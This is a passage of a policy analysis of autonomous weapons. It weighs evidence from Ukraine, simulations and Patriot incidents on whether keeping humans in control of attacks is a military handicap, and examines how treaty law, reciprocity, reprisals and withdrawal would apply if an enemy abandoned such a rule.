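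Governments act on the payoffs they believe they face, and those beliefs may be wrong. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) warns that states may bring AI into decisions about war because of perceived threats, which companies selling the tools may have exaggerated. In the stag hunt above, R is 4, P is 2, S is 0, and T, the payoff for having the only army with autonomous weapons, is 3. A government that mistakenly puts T at 5 sees a prisoner's dilemma and defects. Its rival, seeing this, then has good reason to defect too. The true value of T depends on how badly an army fares in combat when it keeps people in control and its enemy does not.

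## Whether forces that keep humans in control lose battles

The retired American general David Petraeus and a co-author, Flanagan, stated the critics' premise as a forecast in a Foreign Affairs essay of March 2026, reposted as QOSHE's *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026): "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose." In September 2026, McAuliffe (2026) wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that a battlefield dominated by drones that choose and attack targets alone "has not yet arrived", although hundreds or thousands of them could plausibly be operating within a few years. The evidence so far comes from single strikes, trials and accidents, and much of it concerns machines that a person had approved to attack.

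### Homing, choosing and attacking

People often confuse three kinds of automation. With automated flight and homing, software steers the weapon, sometimes all the way into a target that a person has picked. With automated choice of target, software searches for objects and selects which to strike, but a person may still have to approve. In an attack without approval, nobody confirms the target between the software finding it and the weapon hitting it.

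An attack breaks a strict rule of human control only if no human approved it. But software may choose the target long before any weapon is in the air. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as part of the weapon.

### What the Ukrainian hit rates measure

Pilots fly some small drones into their targets by watching video from the drone's camera. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, reports that these drones reach their targets about 10 to 20% of the time under manual control and about 70 to 80% of the time when software flies the final approach (*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, CSIS, March 2025).

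This gain comes from homing, which the software takes over only after the pilot has found and confirmed the target. The figures that critics cite against human control therefore come from attacks that a person approved.

The study also explains why pilots miss. The video can reach them two or three seconds late, and a truck moving at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres in that time. Hills block the signal, and jammers on either side cut it. Software on board the drone avoids these problems once it has a target. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) reported that the software reduced the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. The two sets of figures agree, since an army needs on average about eight drones per hit (1/0.12) at a hit rate of 12%, and 1.3 at 75%.

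There are several reasons to treat the figures as rough:

- They come from interviews. Several people in Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them, but some of those companies sell the software. The study describes no trial in which pilots and software attacked the same targets.
- The baseline is low. Elsewhere in the study, operators say that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50% of the time. Against those pilots, software improves the rate by a factor of between 1.4 and 2.7, well short of the three to four times in the study's summary.
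- A hit means striking within a "reasonable radius". The drone reaches the tank, but not necessarily a spot where it does serious damage.
- Few drones had the software. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. If the best units got them first, part of the difference is due to the units.

Even if the true gain is half as large, it matters in a war of attrition. But an army can get it while still requiring human approval. An army can also beat jamming without automating anything. Both armies fly drones that trail a thin optical cable, which radio jammers can't affect, so the pilot sees the target until impact. The cable adds weight and can snag.

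### Attacks without approval

In March 2025 Bondar wrote that engagement decisions in Ukraine "remain squarely in the human domain". By April 2026 Bondar's view of the Russian side had changed. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, published that month, concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. The V2Us that Ukrainian technicians examined lacked the parts an operator would need to control them but carried a computer able to run recognition software. In flight, V2Us seemed to choose targets independently and to coordinate by recognising markings on one another. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates the first known combat use to February 2025, citing Ukrainian military intelligence. The V2U's design and behaviour suggest that it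 attacks without human approval, but they do not show how often it hits or whether it does better than a piloted drone.

The strike that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 gives a little more detail about the weapon, which did not perform well. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the strike. About six drones flew in a group without transmitting radio signals. Investigators found no antennas for an operator's link, and the software listed the kinds of object to attack. They believe an operator sent each drone to a particular place, such as a petrol station, where it picked out a target such as a propane tank by itself. Some of the AI-equipped drones failed to explode. The drone that killed the three people never reached its target. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled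 drone* (2026), it failed to get around a building near the petrol station and blew up close by.

Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, supplied most of this evidence. They showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article does not show that of the drone that killed the three. Outside observers can also mistake a piloted weapon for an autonomous one. A Russian operator of the Lancet, another attack drone, described a feature that "takes over and does the job" at the end of the flight. But when the manufacturer credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones, Ukrainian specialists studied the video and told CSIS that a person had probably steered them.

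We can learn even less about performance from Ukraine's autonomous attack near Bakhmut. The ten quadcopters had instructions to destroy everything they encountered, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), and nobody watched the attack. The manufacturer's chief executive said that piloted drones sent afterwards to inspect the area found two bodies. Nobody has said how many of the ten quadcopters found anything to attack, so the two deaths don't give a reliable success rate, though two in ten would be within the range for ordinary manual flying. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), a summary of reporting by Ars Technica, notes that it is unclear how the quadcopters compared with human pilots.

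Operators still choose the targets for most drones in the war. Meduza reports that both armies have so far used machine vision on a large scale only to follow a target that an operator has already chosen. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, concluded in September that AI helps drones and missiles cope with jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

### Five simulated dogfights

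The best-known combat contest between a human and a machine took place in a simulator. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the finals of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which AI programs flew F-16 fighters against each other using only guns. The winning program, built by Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot in all five rounds.

The trial tested automated flying and shooting at very close range. Each aircraft had one possible target, so the program never had to tell an enemy from an airliner or a friendly aircraft. Overt Defense's *AI Pilot Beats Human in AlphaDogfight Trials Finale* (2020) points out that the programs had perfect information about the fight, which the organisers could only partly recreate for Banger. The winning program also relied on head-on gun attacks, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. The Next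 Web (2020) quotes DARPA's own programme manager cautioning that "Modeling and simulation is doomed to succeed", and warns that the program could have been exploiting a quirk of the simulator.

DARPA then moved to real aircraft, as it had said it would in an announcement that DefenceTalk reproduced as *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis*. AI programs began flying a modified F-16 in December 2022, and in September 2023 the aircraft fought practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA said in April 2024 that the safety pilots had never needed to take over during the dogfights, but it did not say who had won. The flight tests show that software can fly a fighter safely in practice dogfights, but not whether the 5–0 result would carry over to real aircraft.

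Kendall, the former Pentagon weapons buyer, flew in the aircraft in May 2024 as Air Force secretary. He told the Associated Press that he would trust its software to decide whether to launch weapons, but that people would always oversee their use. In a Swedish test the following year, Saab, which makes the Gripen fighter, let an AI program from the German company Helsing fly one in practice combat at long range. The software manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire, but the decision to fire stayed with the pilot.

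Needing human approval to fire is a much greater disadvantage in a gun duel than at long range. In a turning fight, chances to shoot last a fraction of a second, and a person on the ground who had to approve each burst would miss nearly all of them. A long-range missile may fly for a minute or more before it arrives, so the second or two that a pilot takes to approve the launch matters much less. A pilot could also approve a whole duel at once by telling the software to fight one identified enemy aircraft. The pilot would then have chosen the target, and the software would only need to aim.

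### Missile defence and the Patriot shootings

Automation's advantage in speed is best established in missile defence. A ship's radar can't see a missile skimming the waves until it comes over the horizon, perhaps 27 kilometres away. The missile then arrives in about 80 seconds at the speed of sound, or 26 seconds at three times that speed. If an operator needs ten seconds to judge each contact, one person can approve only two shots in 26 seconds, before allowing any time for the interceptor to fly. A dozen missiles arriving together at that speed would need at least six operators.

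Sauer and Human Rights Watch both accept automatic defences of this kind, so the two sides hardly disagree about the case where speed matters most.

The US Army's use of Patriot, a ground-based missile defence, in the 2003 invasion of Iraq showed that this speed can endanger friendly forces. According to the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and hit at least eight. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March, killing its crew of two, and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

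A person approved the attack on the Tornado. A British board of inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as a radar-homing missile. The crew believed they were under attack, had about a minute to decide, and fired. Their training had focused more on recognising general kinds of threat than on spotting false alarms. In the F/A-18 case, by contrast, the crew thought a ballistic missile was coming and ordered the launchers to get ready, according to Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018). The system was in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready caused it to fire.

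Human control failed in both cases, but for different reasons. The crew that shot down the Tornado could have refused to fire but had no independent information on which to base a refusal. The crew that shot down the F/A-18 apparently did not realise that they were giving the order to fire. Adding an approval button would not have helped either crew much. The Defense Science Board emphasised that the Patriot ran largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties over an area with about 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually.

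Critics of human control are right that a slower Patriot defence might have let missiles through. But shooting down friendly aircraft is a military loss as well as a moral one, because pilots who fear their own side's missiles fly differently. On 24 March an American F-16 pilot whose instruments showed a radar lock fired at the source, which turned out to be a Patriot battery.

### No clean comparison

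None of these cases compares a force that requires human approval for its attacks with an otherwise equal force that does not. A proper test would give two units the same drones, software, targets and jamming, and let only one attack without approval. It would count wasted munitions and friendly losses as well as hits. The Ukrainian figures compare manual steering with homing, DARPA's trial compared a pilot with a program, and the Bakhmut attack had no comparison group. In the simulated arms races, Wilmes assumed the effect of extra operators instead of measuring it.

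The war in Ukraine does not settle the question yet either, because neither army has had to fight an enemy that attacks mostly without human approval. Both still keep people in control of nearly every attack. Petraeus and Flanagan estimate that the two sides launch 200,000 remote-controlled drones a month. They also estimate that thousands of drones can find and strike targets without continuous control, among millions of piloted ones.

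The war does show that a force that keeps people in control can win battles against a similar enemy. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only ground robots and drones, all remotely controlled by people. The machines destroyed the positions, and Ukrainian infantry then took ground that they still held in March 2026. Petraeus and Flanagan, who describe the attack, say that careful planning kept Russian jamming from stopping any of the machines. No one has reported that the defenders had autonomous weapons, so the battle is weak evidence about the contest critics have in mind, in which the enemy uses them.

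### When approval is expensive

The military disadvantage of requiring human approval depends on how long the attacker has to decide, how many targets appear at once and whether the radio link still works. The ratings below are for a strict rule, under which a person must approve each target during the mission.

| Situation | Time to decide | Link | Cost of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned strike on a refinery or bridge | Days or weeks | Not needed for approval | Almost none |
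| Vehicle that the pilot sees before jamming begins | Seconds to minutes | Works until approval | Small |
| One slow drone approaching a defended site | Minutes | Crew is on the spot | Small |
| Target that appears after jamming has cut the link | Any | Gone | The whole attack |
| Many fast missiles at once | Seconds | Crew is on the spot | Very large |
| Gun duel between aircraft | Fractions of a second | Fails if the pilot is remote | Very large |

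Ukraine's long-range strikes show that requiring human approval is only a small handicap against fixed targets. Bondar describes the Lyutyi, a drone that reportedly carried out up to 80% of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. People study the target long before launch, and the operator receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages that covers the target and the flight minute by minute. The drone flies parts of the route by itself, but a person mostly steers the final approach, in one case to a target more than 1,250 kilometres away.

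A pilot attacking a moving target at the front can often mark it before jamming cuts the link. The portable jammers that Russian units place around valuable equipment reach 200 to 300 metres, while recognition software worked in combat at about a kilometre on average. Larger jammers cover much wider areas, where following the rule can make the whole attack fail.

As a rough calculation, suppose 100 drones with homing software would hit 75 targets if the link to their operators always worked, and that a share *s* of the targets come into view only after it has failed. An army that requires live approval gets 75 × (1 − *s*) hits. An army that doesn't require approval loses a share *w* of its attacks because the software picks decoys, wrecks or friendly vehicles that a person would have rejected, so it gets 75 × (1 − *w*) useful hits. Requiring approval reduces useful hits only if *s* is larger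 than *w*.

If *s* is 20% and *w* is 5%, the army that asks gets 60 hits and the one that doesn't gets 71. That is a real handicap, but manual steering at a 15% hit rate would get only 15. In this example, most of the gain over manual steering comes from the homing software, and skipping approval adds a modest amount. If *s* rises to 60% because the enemy jams a whole sector, the army that asks gets only 30 hits and the critics' premise starts to look right. If decoys push *w* above *s*, asking a person is the better tactic even for an army with no scruples. Neither share can be worked out from the hit rates from Ukraine, and both must change from month to month as each side adapts its jamming and decoys.

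Saturation attacks pose a different problem, because targets queue for approval. The number of decisions a crew can make is the number of operators times the time available, divided by the time each decision takes. A propeller-driven attack drone at 180 km/h needs ten minutes to cover 30 kilometres, long enough for one operator to make 60 ten-second decisions. Human approval is rarely the bottleneck against such drones, and the defenders will probably run short of interceptors first. Against fast missiles, the same operator has time for two decisions. An army can shorten each decision to a second, but its operators then give the same kind of approval as the crew that shot down the Tornado.

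Attackers can exploit this. *Swords and Shields*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, notes that militaries are developing drone swarms to overwhelm air defences, and that the effect of autonomy on attack and defence will depend on which uses spread and how reliably the weapons work when an enemy interferes. A defender facing such a swarm has a good reason to automate, but that reason doesn't apply to the attacker, who chose the time and the targets.

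### Approval in advance

Control in advance, as Devitt and General Perkins propose, could avoid much of the disadvantage of live approval if commanders set the area, the period and the kind of target. Petraeus and Flanagan recommend a similar approach, although they warn of losing. In their example, a commander lets machines strike armoured vehicles moving inside a defined corridor, but requires a person to confirm any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. Inside the corridor, the machines would need no link and would never wait in a queue for approval.

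This removes the delay and the need for communication. But the commander decides without seeing the target, so the machine has to identify it, and how often it does so correctly depends heavily on who else is in the area. Suppose the software recognises 90% of military vehicles and mistakes 5% of civilian ones for military. On an empty stretch of front with 95 military vehicles and five civilian ones, it attacks about 86 vehicles, and roughly one attack in 340 is on a civilian vehicle. In a town with ten military vehicles and 90 civilian ones, the same software attacks nine military vehicles and four or five civilian ones, so a third of its attacks are mistakes.

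The longer an approval lasts, the less the commander also knows about what a weapon will encounter. A corridor that was empty at dawn may be full of refugees by noon, and a commander who approved attacks there for the day will not know. Keeping the area small and the period short reduces this uncertainty, but the weapon then finds fewer targets. Approval in advance has almost no drawbacks where the enemy is dense, civilians are absent and the targets look distinctive, as on much of the front line in eastern Ukraine and in most naval battles. In cities, an army must either set limits so tight that the weapon is of little use or accept many wrong attacks.

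The two known cases of killing by such drones fit this pattern. Near Bakhmut, the operators approved an area in advance and let the drones attack anything in it. The reported dead were soldiers. In Zaporizhzhia, someone also approved a place and apparently a type of object in advance, but the place was a petrol station in a city. The drone killed three people because it missed, and a human operator attacking the station might well have killed them too.

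## What the law requires when an enemy breaks the rules

An army may find that it is losing battles because its drones wait for human approval and its enemy's no longer do. Whether it may lawfully drop its rule of human control depends partly on why states adopted the rule and partly on how they worded it. Most humanitarian duties hold whatever the enemy does, but many limits on weapons apply only between the states that accepted them.

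### Duties that hold whatever the enemy does

If one party to a contract stops performing, the other can usually stop too, and treaties mostly work the same way. Under Article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a state specially affected by a serious breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Paragraph 5 makes an exception for provisions that protect "the human person" in humanitarian treaties. A government whose captured soldiers are being starved must still feed the enemy soldiers it holds.

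The exception exists because these duties mainly protect individuals rather than governments. Moir (2024), in *Reserving the objectionable*, cites a description of humanitarian treaties as a series of one-sided promises made before the world. A captured conscript did not choose how the war would be fought and should not suffer for it.

In Common Article 1, which opens all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, states promise to respect the conventions "in all circumstances". The ICRC has extended the principle to customary law, the general practices that states accept as legally required, which can bind a state that has signed no treaty. Under Rule 140 in Henckaerts's *Study on customary international humanitarian law*, the duty to respect humanitarian law "does not depend on reciprocity".

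It is less clear whether a duty of human control would still bind a state whose enemy broke it. If states adopt the duty because a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity, as Rosert and Sauer want campaigners to argue, it protects people, including enemy soldiers, and one side's breach would not release the other. If they adopt it to stop fast machines from escalating a crisis, it looks more like arms control, which a state can usually suspend when a rival cheats. Lawyers would look for the states' reasons in the treaty's preamble and negotiating record, so the campaigners' choice of argument could affect whether the duty survives a breach.

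### How weapons treaties differ

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of poison gas, but its parties agreed to be bound only "as between themselves". Many of them, including Britain, France and the Soviet Union, also entered reservations, which limit what a state accepts. These let them ignore the ban against any enemy whose own or allied forces broke it, so in practice they had promised only not to use gas first.

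The United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (CCW, 1980) drops the right to retaliate but still generally binds members only towards each other. Under Article 7, parties to a protocol stay bound towards each other even if a state outside it joins the war, but they are bound towards that state only if it accepts and applies the protocol and notifies the UN. The Geneva Conventions contain a similar clause, which no longer matters because every state has joined them. The CCW clause would matter a great deal for autonomous weapons, since Russia and the United States are likely to stay out of any strict protocol.

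In the chemical weapons treaty of 1993 and the landmine treaty of 1997, each state promises "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon. The promise does not depend on who the enemy is or what it has done, and neither treaty allows reservations to it. The cluster munitions treaty of 2008 follows the same model.

States that want a human control treaty have to decide whether it should bind them when they fight an enemy that rejects it. A CCW protocol would not do so automatically. The separate treaty that Docherty and other campaigners want probably would, if its drafters copied the landmine treaty.

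This distinction weakens the critics' claim that a ban would disarm only law-abiding states. The claim is a fair objection to a treaty like the landmine ban, but a member of a CCW protocol could still use unsupervised weapons against Russia if Russia had not joined. But the protocol would then protect nobody in the war where it was most needed.

Part of a protocol could still bind members fighting states that haven't joined it. The CCW leaves other humanitarian law intact, so a clause that restates customary law would bind a member against any enemy. A protocol that mainly codified existing law, as some diplomats want, would be weaker, but the rules it codified would apply whether or not the enemy had joined.

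### Whether reciprocity still underlies the law

Some scholars think the law depends on reciprocity more than the ICRC admits. The American law professor Sean Watts argues in *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) that the law contains two kinds of reciprocity. Under "obligational" reciprocity, the law operates only between parties with parallel commitments. Under "observational" reciprocity, a party may suspend the rules when its enemy breaks them. The 1925 protocol with its reservations had both kinds. CCW Article 7 keeps the obligational kind, and the landmine treaty has neither.

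The ICRC accepts in its online casebook that reciprocity is relevant to whether a treaty applies, but adds that "there is no reciprocity in respect for treaties". It and Watts disagree mainly about what happens after a breach. The ICRC's position is stronger on prisoners, the wounded and civilians under occupation, because states have expressly ruled out retaliation against them. Watts concedes that legal instruments of the late twentieth century softened the principle of reciprocity. For weapons, the answer depends on the wording of each treaty.

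In *Fairness in Terrorist War (1)*, Mark Osiel (2012), a law professor at the University of Iowa, uses the war on terrorism to ask whether the law of war is fair to a state whose enemies ignore it. In *The End of Reciprocity*, the book that contains this chapter, he rejects simple tit-for-tat. Osiel argues that the reciprocity that matters is a state's contribution to a worldwide system of restraint that benefits everyone in the long run. Opinio Juris' review of the book, *Mark Osiel, The End of Reciprocity* (2009), calls the issue crucial and links the loss of reciprocity to the rise of international criminal law, which punishes individuals for war crimes.

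The political scientist Bryan Peeler separates what the law requires from why states obey it. In *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (Lieber Institute, 2025), he notes that Ukraine presents its treatment of Russian prisoners as proof of its commitment to the law and expects the same in return. In *Reciprocity Without Retaliation* (Lieber Institute, 2026), he recalls that Senator John McCain, a former prisoner of war, wanted the United States to obey the Geneva Conventions even against terrorists who did not, partly to preserve its own claims to good treatment. Governments in such cases expect their restraint to benefit them with allies or in later wars, even if the present enemy never returns it.

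Prisoners are a favourable example for this argument because feeding and sheltering them seldom loses a battle. If an army keeps human control under heavy jamming, most of its attacks may fail, so the expected reward from allies and future enemies would have to be much larger to justify keeping the rule.

### Reprisals

A belligerent reprisal is an act that would normally break the laws of war, done to make an enemy stop its own violations. Unlike suspending a treaty, a reprisal leaves the rule in force and makes a temporary exception to it. Under Rule 145 of the ICRC's study, reprisals that international law does not forbid are still "subject to stringent conditions".

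Moir's *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law* lists demanding conditions for a lawful reprisal. The enemy must have acted unlawfully first. The government must seek compliance, not revenge, give reasonable notice, try other means and announce publicly that it is taking a reprisal. The reprisal must be proportionate, be authorised at government level and end when the enemy complies.

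States have also steadily reduced the list of permissible targets for reprisals. They banned reprisals against prisoners of war in 1929, against the wounded, medical staff and civilians in occupied territory in 1949, and against cultural property in 1954. The ICRC's study lists as customary the bans on reprisals against people and objects protected by the Geneva Conventions (Rule 146) and against cultural property (Rule 147). Under its Rule 148, parties to a civil war have no right to reprisals. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, bans reprisals against enemy civilians everywhere, civilian objects, the natural environment, and works such as dams whose destruction could release dangerous forces.

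For members of that protocol, almost the only people left to target in reprisal are enemy combatants, whom an army may attack anyway. Moir concludes that a lawful reprisal now means using a lawful weapon in an unlawful way, or using a prohibited weapon. The second is ruled out if states have banned the weapon "under any circumstances". Using unsupervised drones could fall into either category, depending on how the treaty described the offence.

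The record of reprisals gives governments little reason to rely on them. Britain and Germany both justified the escalation of indiscriminate bombing in the Second World War as reprisal, and the V in Germany's V-weapons stood for *Vergeltung*, or retaliation. Some lawyers think threatening a reprisal deters violations better than carrying one out, although Moir points out that this is hard to prove. The accused side usually denies the breach, treats the reprisal as a new violation and retaliates. This would happen easily with autonomous weapons, because an army can claim that a particular drone had a human operator.

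Britain has tried to keep more room for reprisals than most states. When it ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it reserved the right to take otherwise forbidden measures if an enemy made serious and deliberate attacks on civilians or protected objects. The government would first issue a formal warning and decide at the highest level. The measures would be proportionate, respect the 1949 Geneva Conventions and stop when the violations stopped. Moir reads the reservation as covering attacks on enemy civilians generally and considers it impermissible because it defeats the purpose of the protocol. If he is right, Britain may be bound by the protocol's ban on such reprisals anyway, or may not be a party to the protocol at all, depending on a disputed point of treaty law. France, Germany, Italy and Egypt made vaguer declarations, which reserve only responses that international law already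 allows.

An enemy that used unsupervised drones only against British troops would not trigger this reservation. One that deliberately struck British cities with them could trigger it because of the targets, whether or not a person had approved the attacks.

### The dispute over Kupreškić

The main modern judgment on reprisals, *The Prosecutor v. Zoran Kupreskic* (2000), arose from the killing of Bosnian Muslim villagers by Bosnian Croat forces at Ahmići in April 1993. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected the argument that crimes by one side excuse crimes by the other. It also found that customary law prohibits reprisals against civilians, a prohibition that would bind even states not party to Additional Protocol I.

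The judges accepted that there was little state practice, but reasoned that on fundamental questions a customary rule can emerge from states' beliefs about the law, under the influence of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". These phrases come from the Martens clause, which treaties on war have repeated since 1899 to cover cases that no treaty regulates.

Critics attacked both the need for this finding and the evidence for it. Bosnia and Croatia were both parties to Additional Protocol I without reservations, so the protocol already prohibited such reprisals. The villagers were also under the control of the attacking forces, so the Fourth Geneva Convention protected them. As evidence of custom, the judges relied on the number of states that had joined the protocol, but joining a treaty does not show that a state thinks the rule would bind it without the treaty.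 The British military manual rejects the finding as contrary to most state practice. *Judicial Lawmaking, Discourse Theory, ICTY on Belligerent Reprisals* argues that the judges were advocating a norm they considered valid, not identifying an existing one.

The tribunal's appeal judges reversed three of the convictions in October 2001 because the evidence was weak, not because of the reasoning on reprisals (International Crimes Database, *Kupreškić et al*). The legal dispute has continued. Ford, a former US official, described his exchange on the question with Scott Sagan and Alan Weiner in the journal International Security (*Are Belligerent Reprisals against Civilians Legal?*, 2021). The ICRC finds it difficult to say either that a specific customary ban has formed or that the old right survives. Moir thinks a ban is more likely than not, given that 174 states have joined the protocol and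 opposition is rare, but concludes that it probably does not bind Britain and the United States because they have consistently objected to it.

Many supporters of human control invoke the Martens clause against autonomous weapons, and the CCW's preamble repeats its language. A court that followed the Yugoslavia tribunal's reasoning could find that customary law requires human control even before most armies practise it. Governments would probably resist such a finding, as Britain resisted *Kupreškić*. Even if the duty became customary for everyone else, Russia and the United States could claim to be exempt because they have objected to binding rules throughout.

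### State A and its enemy B

Suppose state A has accepted a rule that a person must approve every attack, and state B invades it with drones that attack A's troops without human approval. A's commanders want to switch off the approval step in their own drones. The table shows whether they may do so when fighting B, leaving aside any duty of human control under customary law.

| Form of A's commitment | B never accepted the rule | B accepted the rule and broke it |
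|---|---|---|
| National policy or political declaration | Yes, A can change its orders | Yes |
| Treaty with reservations like those of 1925 | Yes | Yes, while the reservation applies |
| CCW protocol with ordinary wording | Yes, unless B accepts and applies the protocol and notifies the UN | Perhaps, by suspending it or as a reprisal |
| CCW protocol that applies "in all circumstances" | Probably, because Article 7 still limits it to members | No |
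| Separate treaty with "never under any circumstances" | No | No |

A cannot rely on reprisal if B never accepted the rule. A reprisal must answer an earlier unlawful act, and B breaks no law by using a weapon it never agreed to give up, as long as it aims at soldiers and follows the general rules on attacks. Under a CCW protocol, A does not need a reprisal against such an enemy. Under a treaty like the landmine ban, A remains bound even though B has done nothing illegal.

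If B did accept the protocol, A has two possible arguments, both uncertain. A could suspend the protocol towards B, but B would reply that the rule protects the human person and so falls under the exception in Article 60(5). Or A could take a reprisal, after a warning and with its government's approval, unless the protocol ruled this out with wording such as "in all circumstances". Under the British military manual, reprisals are already ruled out for booby-traps, incendiary weapons and anti-vehicle mines, which CCW protocols cover.

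Where A may answer in kind, it may target only B's soldiers and military objects. Prisoners, the wounded and civilians remain protected whatever B has done. The other rules on attacks remain in force, including the duties to do everything feasible to verify a target and to call off an attack if the target is the wrong one. Software accurate enough for an empty stretch of front may therefore be illegal to use in a town. The ICTY also suggested in *Kupreškić* that repeated attacks, each of doubtful legality, can be unlawful together. On that view, an army could not defend a large drone campaign merely by showing that each strike was arguably legal.

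If B fights alongside C, which has joined the protocol and complied with it, A may send unsupervised drones against B's troops but not against C's. Where the two armies share a sector, A would have to use drones that can tell them apart or keep people in the decision to attack either army. The second option would also protect B's troops from unsupervised attack, even though B uses such drones itself.

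The form of the treaty also affects deterrence. If a treaty forbids a state to answer cheating in kind, it removes the threat that sustains restraint in the repeated game. The state can then respond only by other means, such as sanctions, war crimes trials where the attacks were also crimes, or heavier use of lawful weapons. Permitting an answer in kind preserves the threat, but lets either side escape the rule by alleging a breach that nobody can check. States could reduce that danger by requiring a warning and an independent finding of a breach first, although an army under attack by drones is unlikely to wait for the finding.

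### Leaving the treaty

A state that cannot lawfully break a rule in wartime may want to leave the treaty. Under CCW Article 9, withdrawal takes effect one year after notice. If the state is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the conflict or occupation is over and the people protected by humanitarian law have been released and returned home. The landmine treaty requires only six months' notice, but a state at war when that period ends also stays bound until the war is over. A state can leave the chemical weapons treaty on 90 days' notice, even during a war, if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

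Whether a withdrawing state is still bound can depend on the date war begins. Suppose A gives notice under the landmine treaty on 1 January, and its withdrawal is due to take effect on 1 July. If B invades on 30 June, A remains bound for the whole war, but if B invades on 2 July, A is no longer bound. Under the CCW's longer notice period, A would still be bound on both dates.

The bar has less effect in the CCW than its wording suggests, because Article 7 usually frees A from a protocol towards an enemy that hasn't joined it. The bar therefore keeps A bound mainly when the enemy, or one of the enemy's allies, is also a member. Under a treaty like the one on landmines, it keeps A bound towards every state.

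A bar on leaving a treaty during war makes a state's promise worth more to other states, because its government cannot abandon the promise when war makes it inconvenient. But the bar also gives a government that expects an invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace, as several of Russia's neighbours did with the landmine treaty. A treaty on human control would give such governments a further reason to leave early, since a force needs time to test unsupervised weapons before it can rely on them. A longer notice period would make a sudden exit harder, but it could also persuade nervous governments to leave sooner or never to join.

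## How other limits on weapons fared between rivals

Five of Russia's neighbours left the landmine treaty in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared a war with a country that had never joined it. States had faced the same problem before with limits on gas, submarines and bombers. CNAS, which studied attempts at arms control from antiquity to the present, counts a limit as a success if it restrained what states did, even if some states broke it. Results between rivals have ranged from the ban on using gas, which outlasted the Second World War, to the rules on submarine warfare, which the United States dropped on the day Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

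### Poison gas

The 1899 promise to renounce gas shells did not cover gas released from other containers. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the Allied trenches. Britain used chlorine at Loos five months later, and some of it blew back on British troops. Both sides then issued masks and adopted worse agents, such as mustard gas, but gas did not decide any campaign.

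The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war, and in the Second World War the main European powers did not use it against each other's armies, though they were ready to. Britain planned to spray German troops if they landed in 1940. In July 1944 Churchill asked his planners to consider gas attacks on Germany, and they advised that Germany would retaliate against British cities and that gas would slow the Allied advance. Germany was the only country with nerve agents, but the chemist Otto Ambros reportedly told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make them too. Ambros was wrong, but the belief made a gas attack look dangerous for Germany.

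Armies have mostly used gas on people who could not retaliate in kind. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, Japan in China, and Iraq against Iran in the 1980s. In August 2013 the Syrian government killed hundreds of people, by some counts more than a thousand, with the nerve agent sarin near Damascus. It then joined the chemical weapons treaty under threat of American air strikes and handed over 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but kept using sarin and chlorine on rebel-held towns. The United States bombed Syrian bases in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018, but the strikes were too light to end the attacks.

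In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, on Ukrainian troops. Russia denies it. Ukraine belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it could not lawfully respond with chemical weapons even if it had them.

### Submarine attacks on merchant ships

Germany's decision in 1917 to sink merchant ships without warning helped bring the United States into the First World War, and afterwards the naval powers wrote rules against the practice. A 1936 protocol barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship until they had put its crew and passengers in a place of safety, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. Britain, the United States, Japan and Germany all accepted the protocol.

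A submarine that obeyed the rule had to surface, where a single gun on a merchant ship could sink it, and it had no room for the people it was supposed to save. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to report submarines by radio, which made each encounter more dangerous. German submarines began the war in September 1939 under orders to follow the rules, although one sank the liner *Athenia* on the first day of the war with Britain, apparently by mistake. Germany relaxed the orders step by step, and by August 1940 its submarines were allowed to sink almost any ship around Britain on sight.

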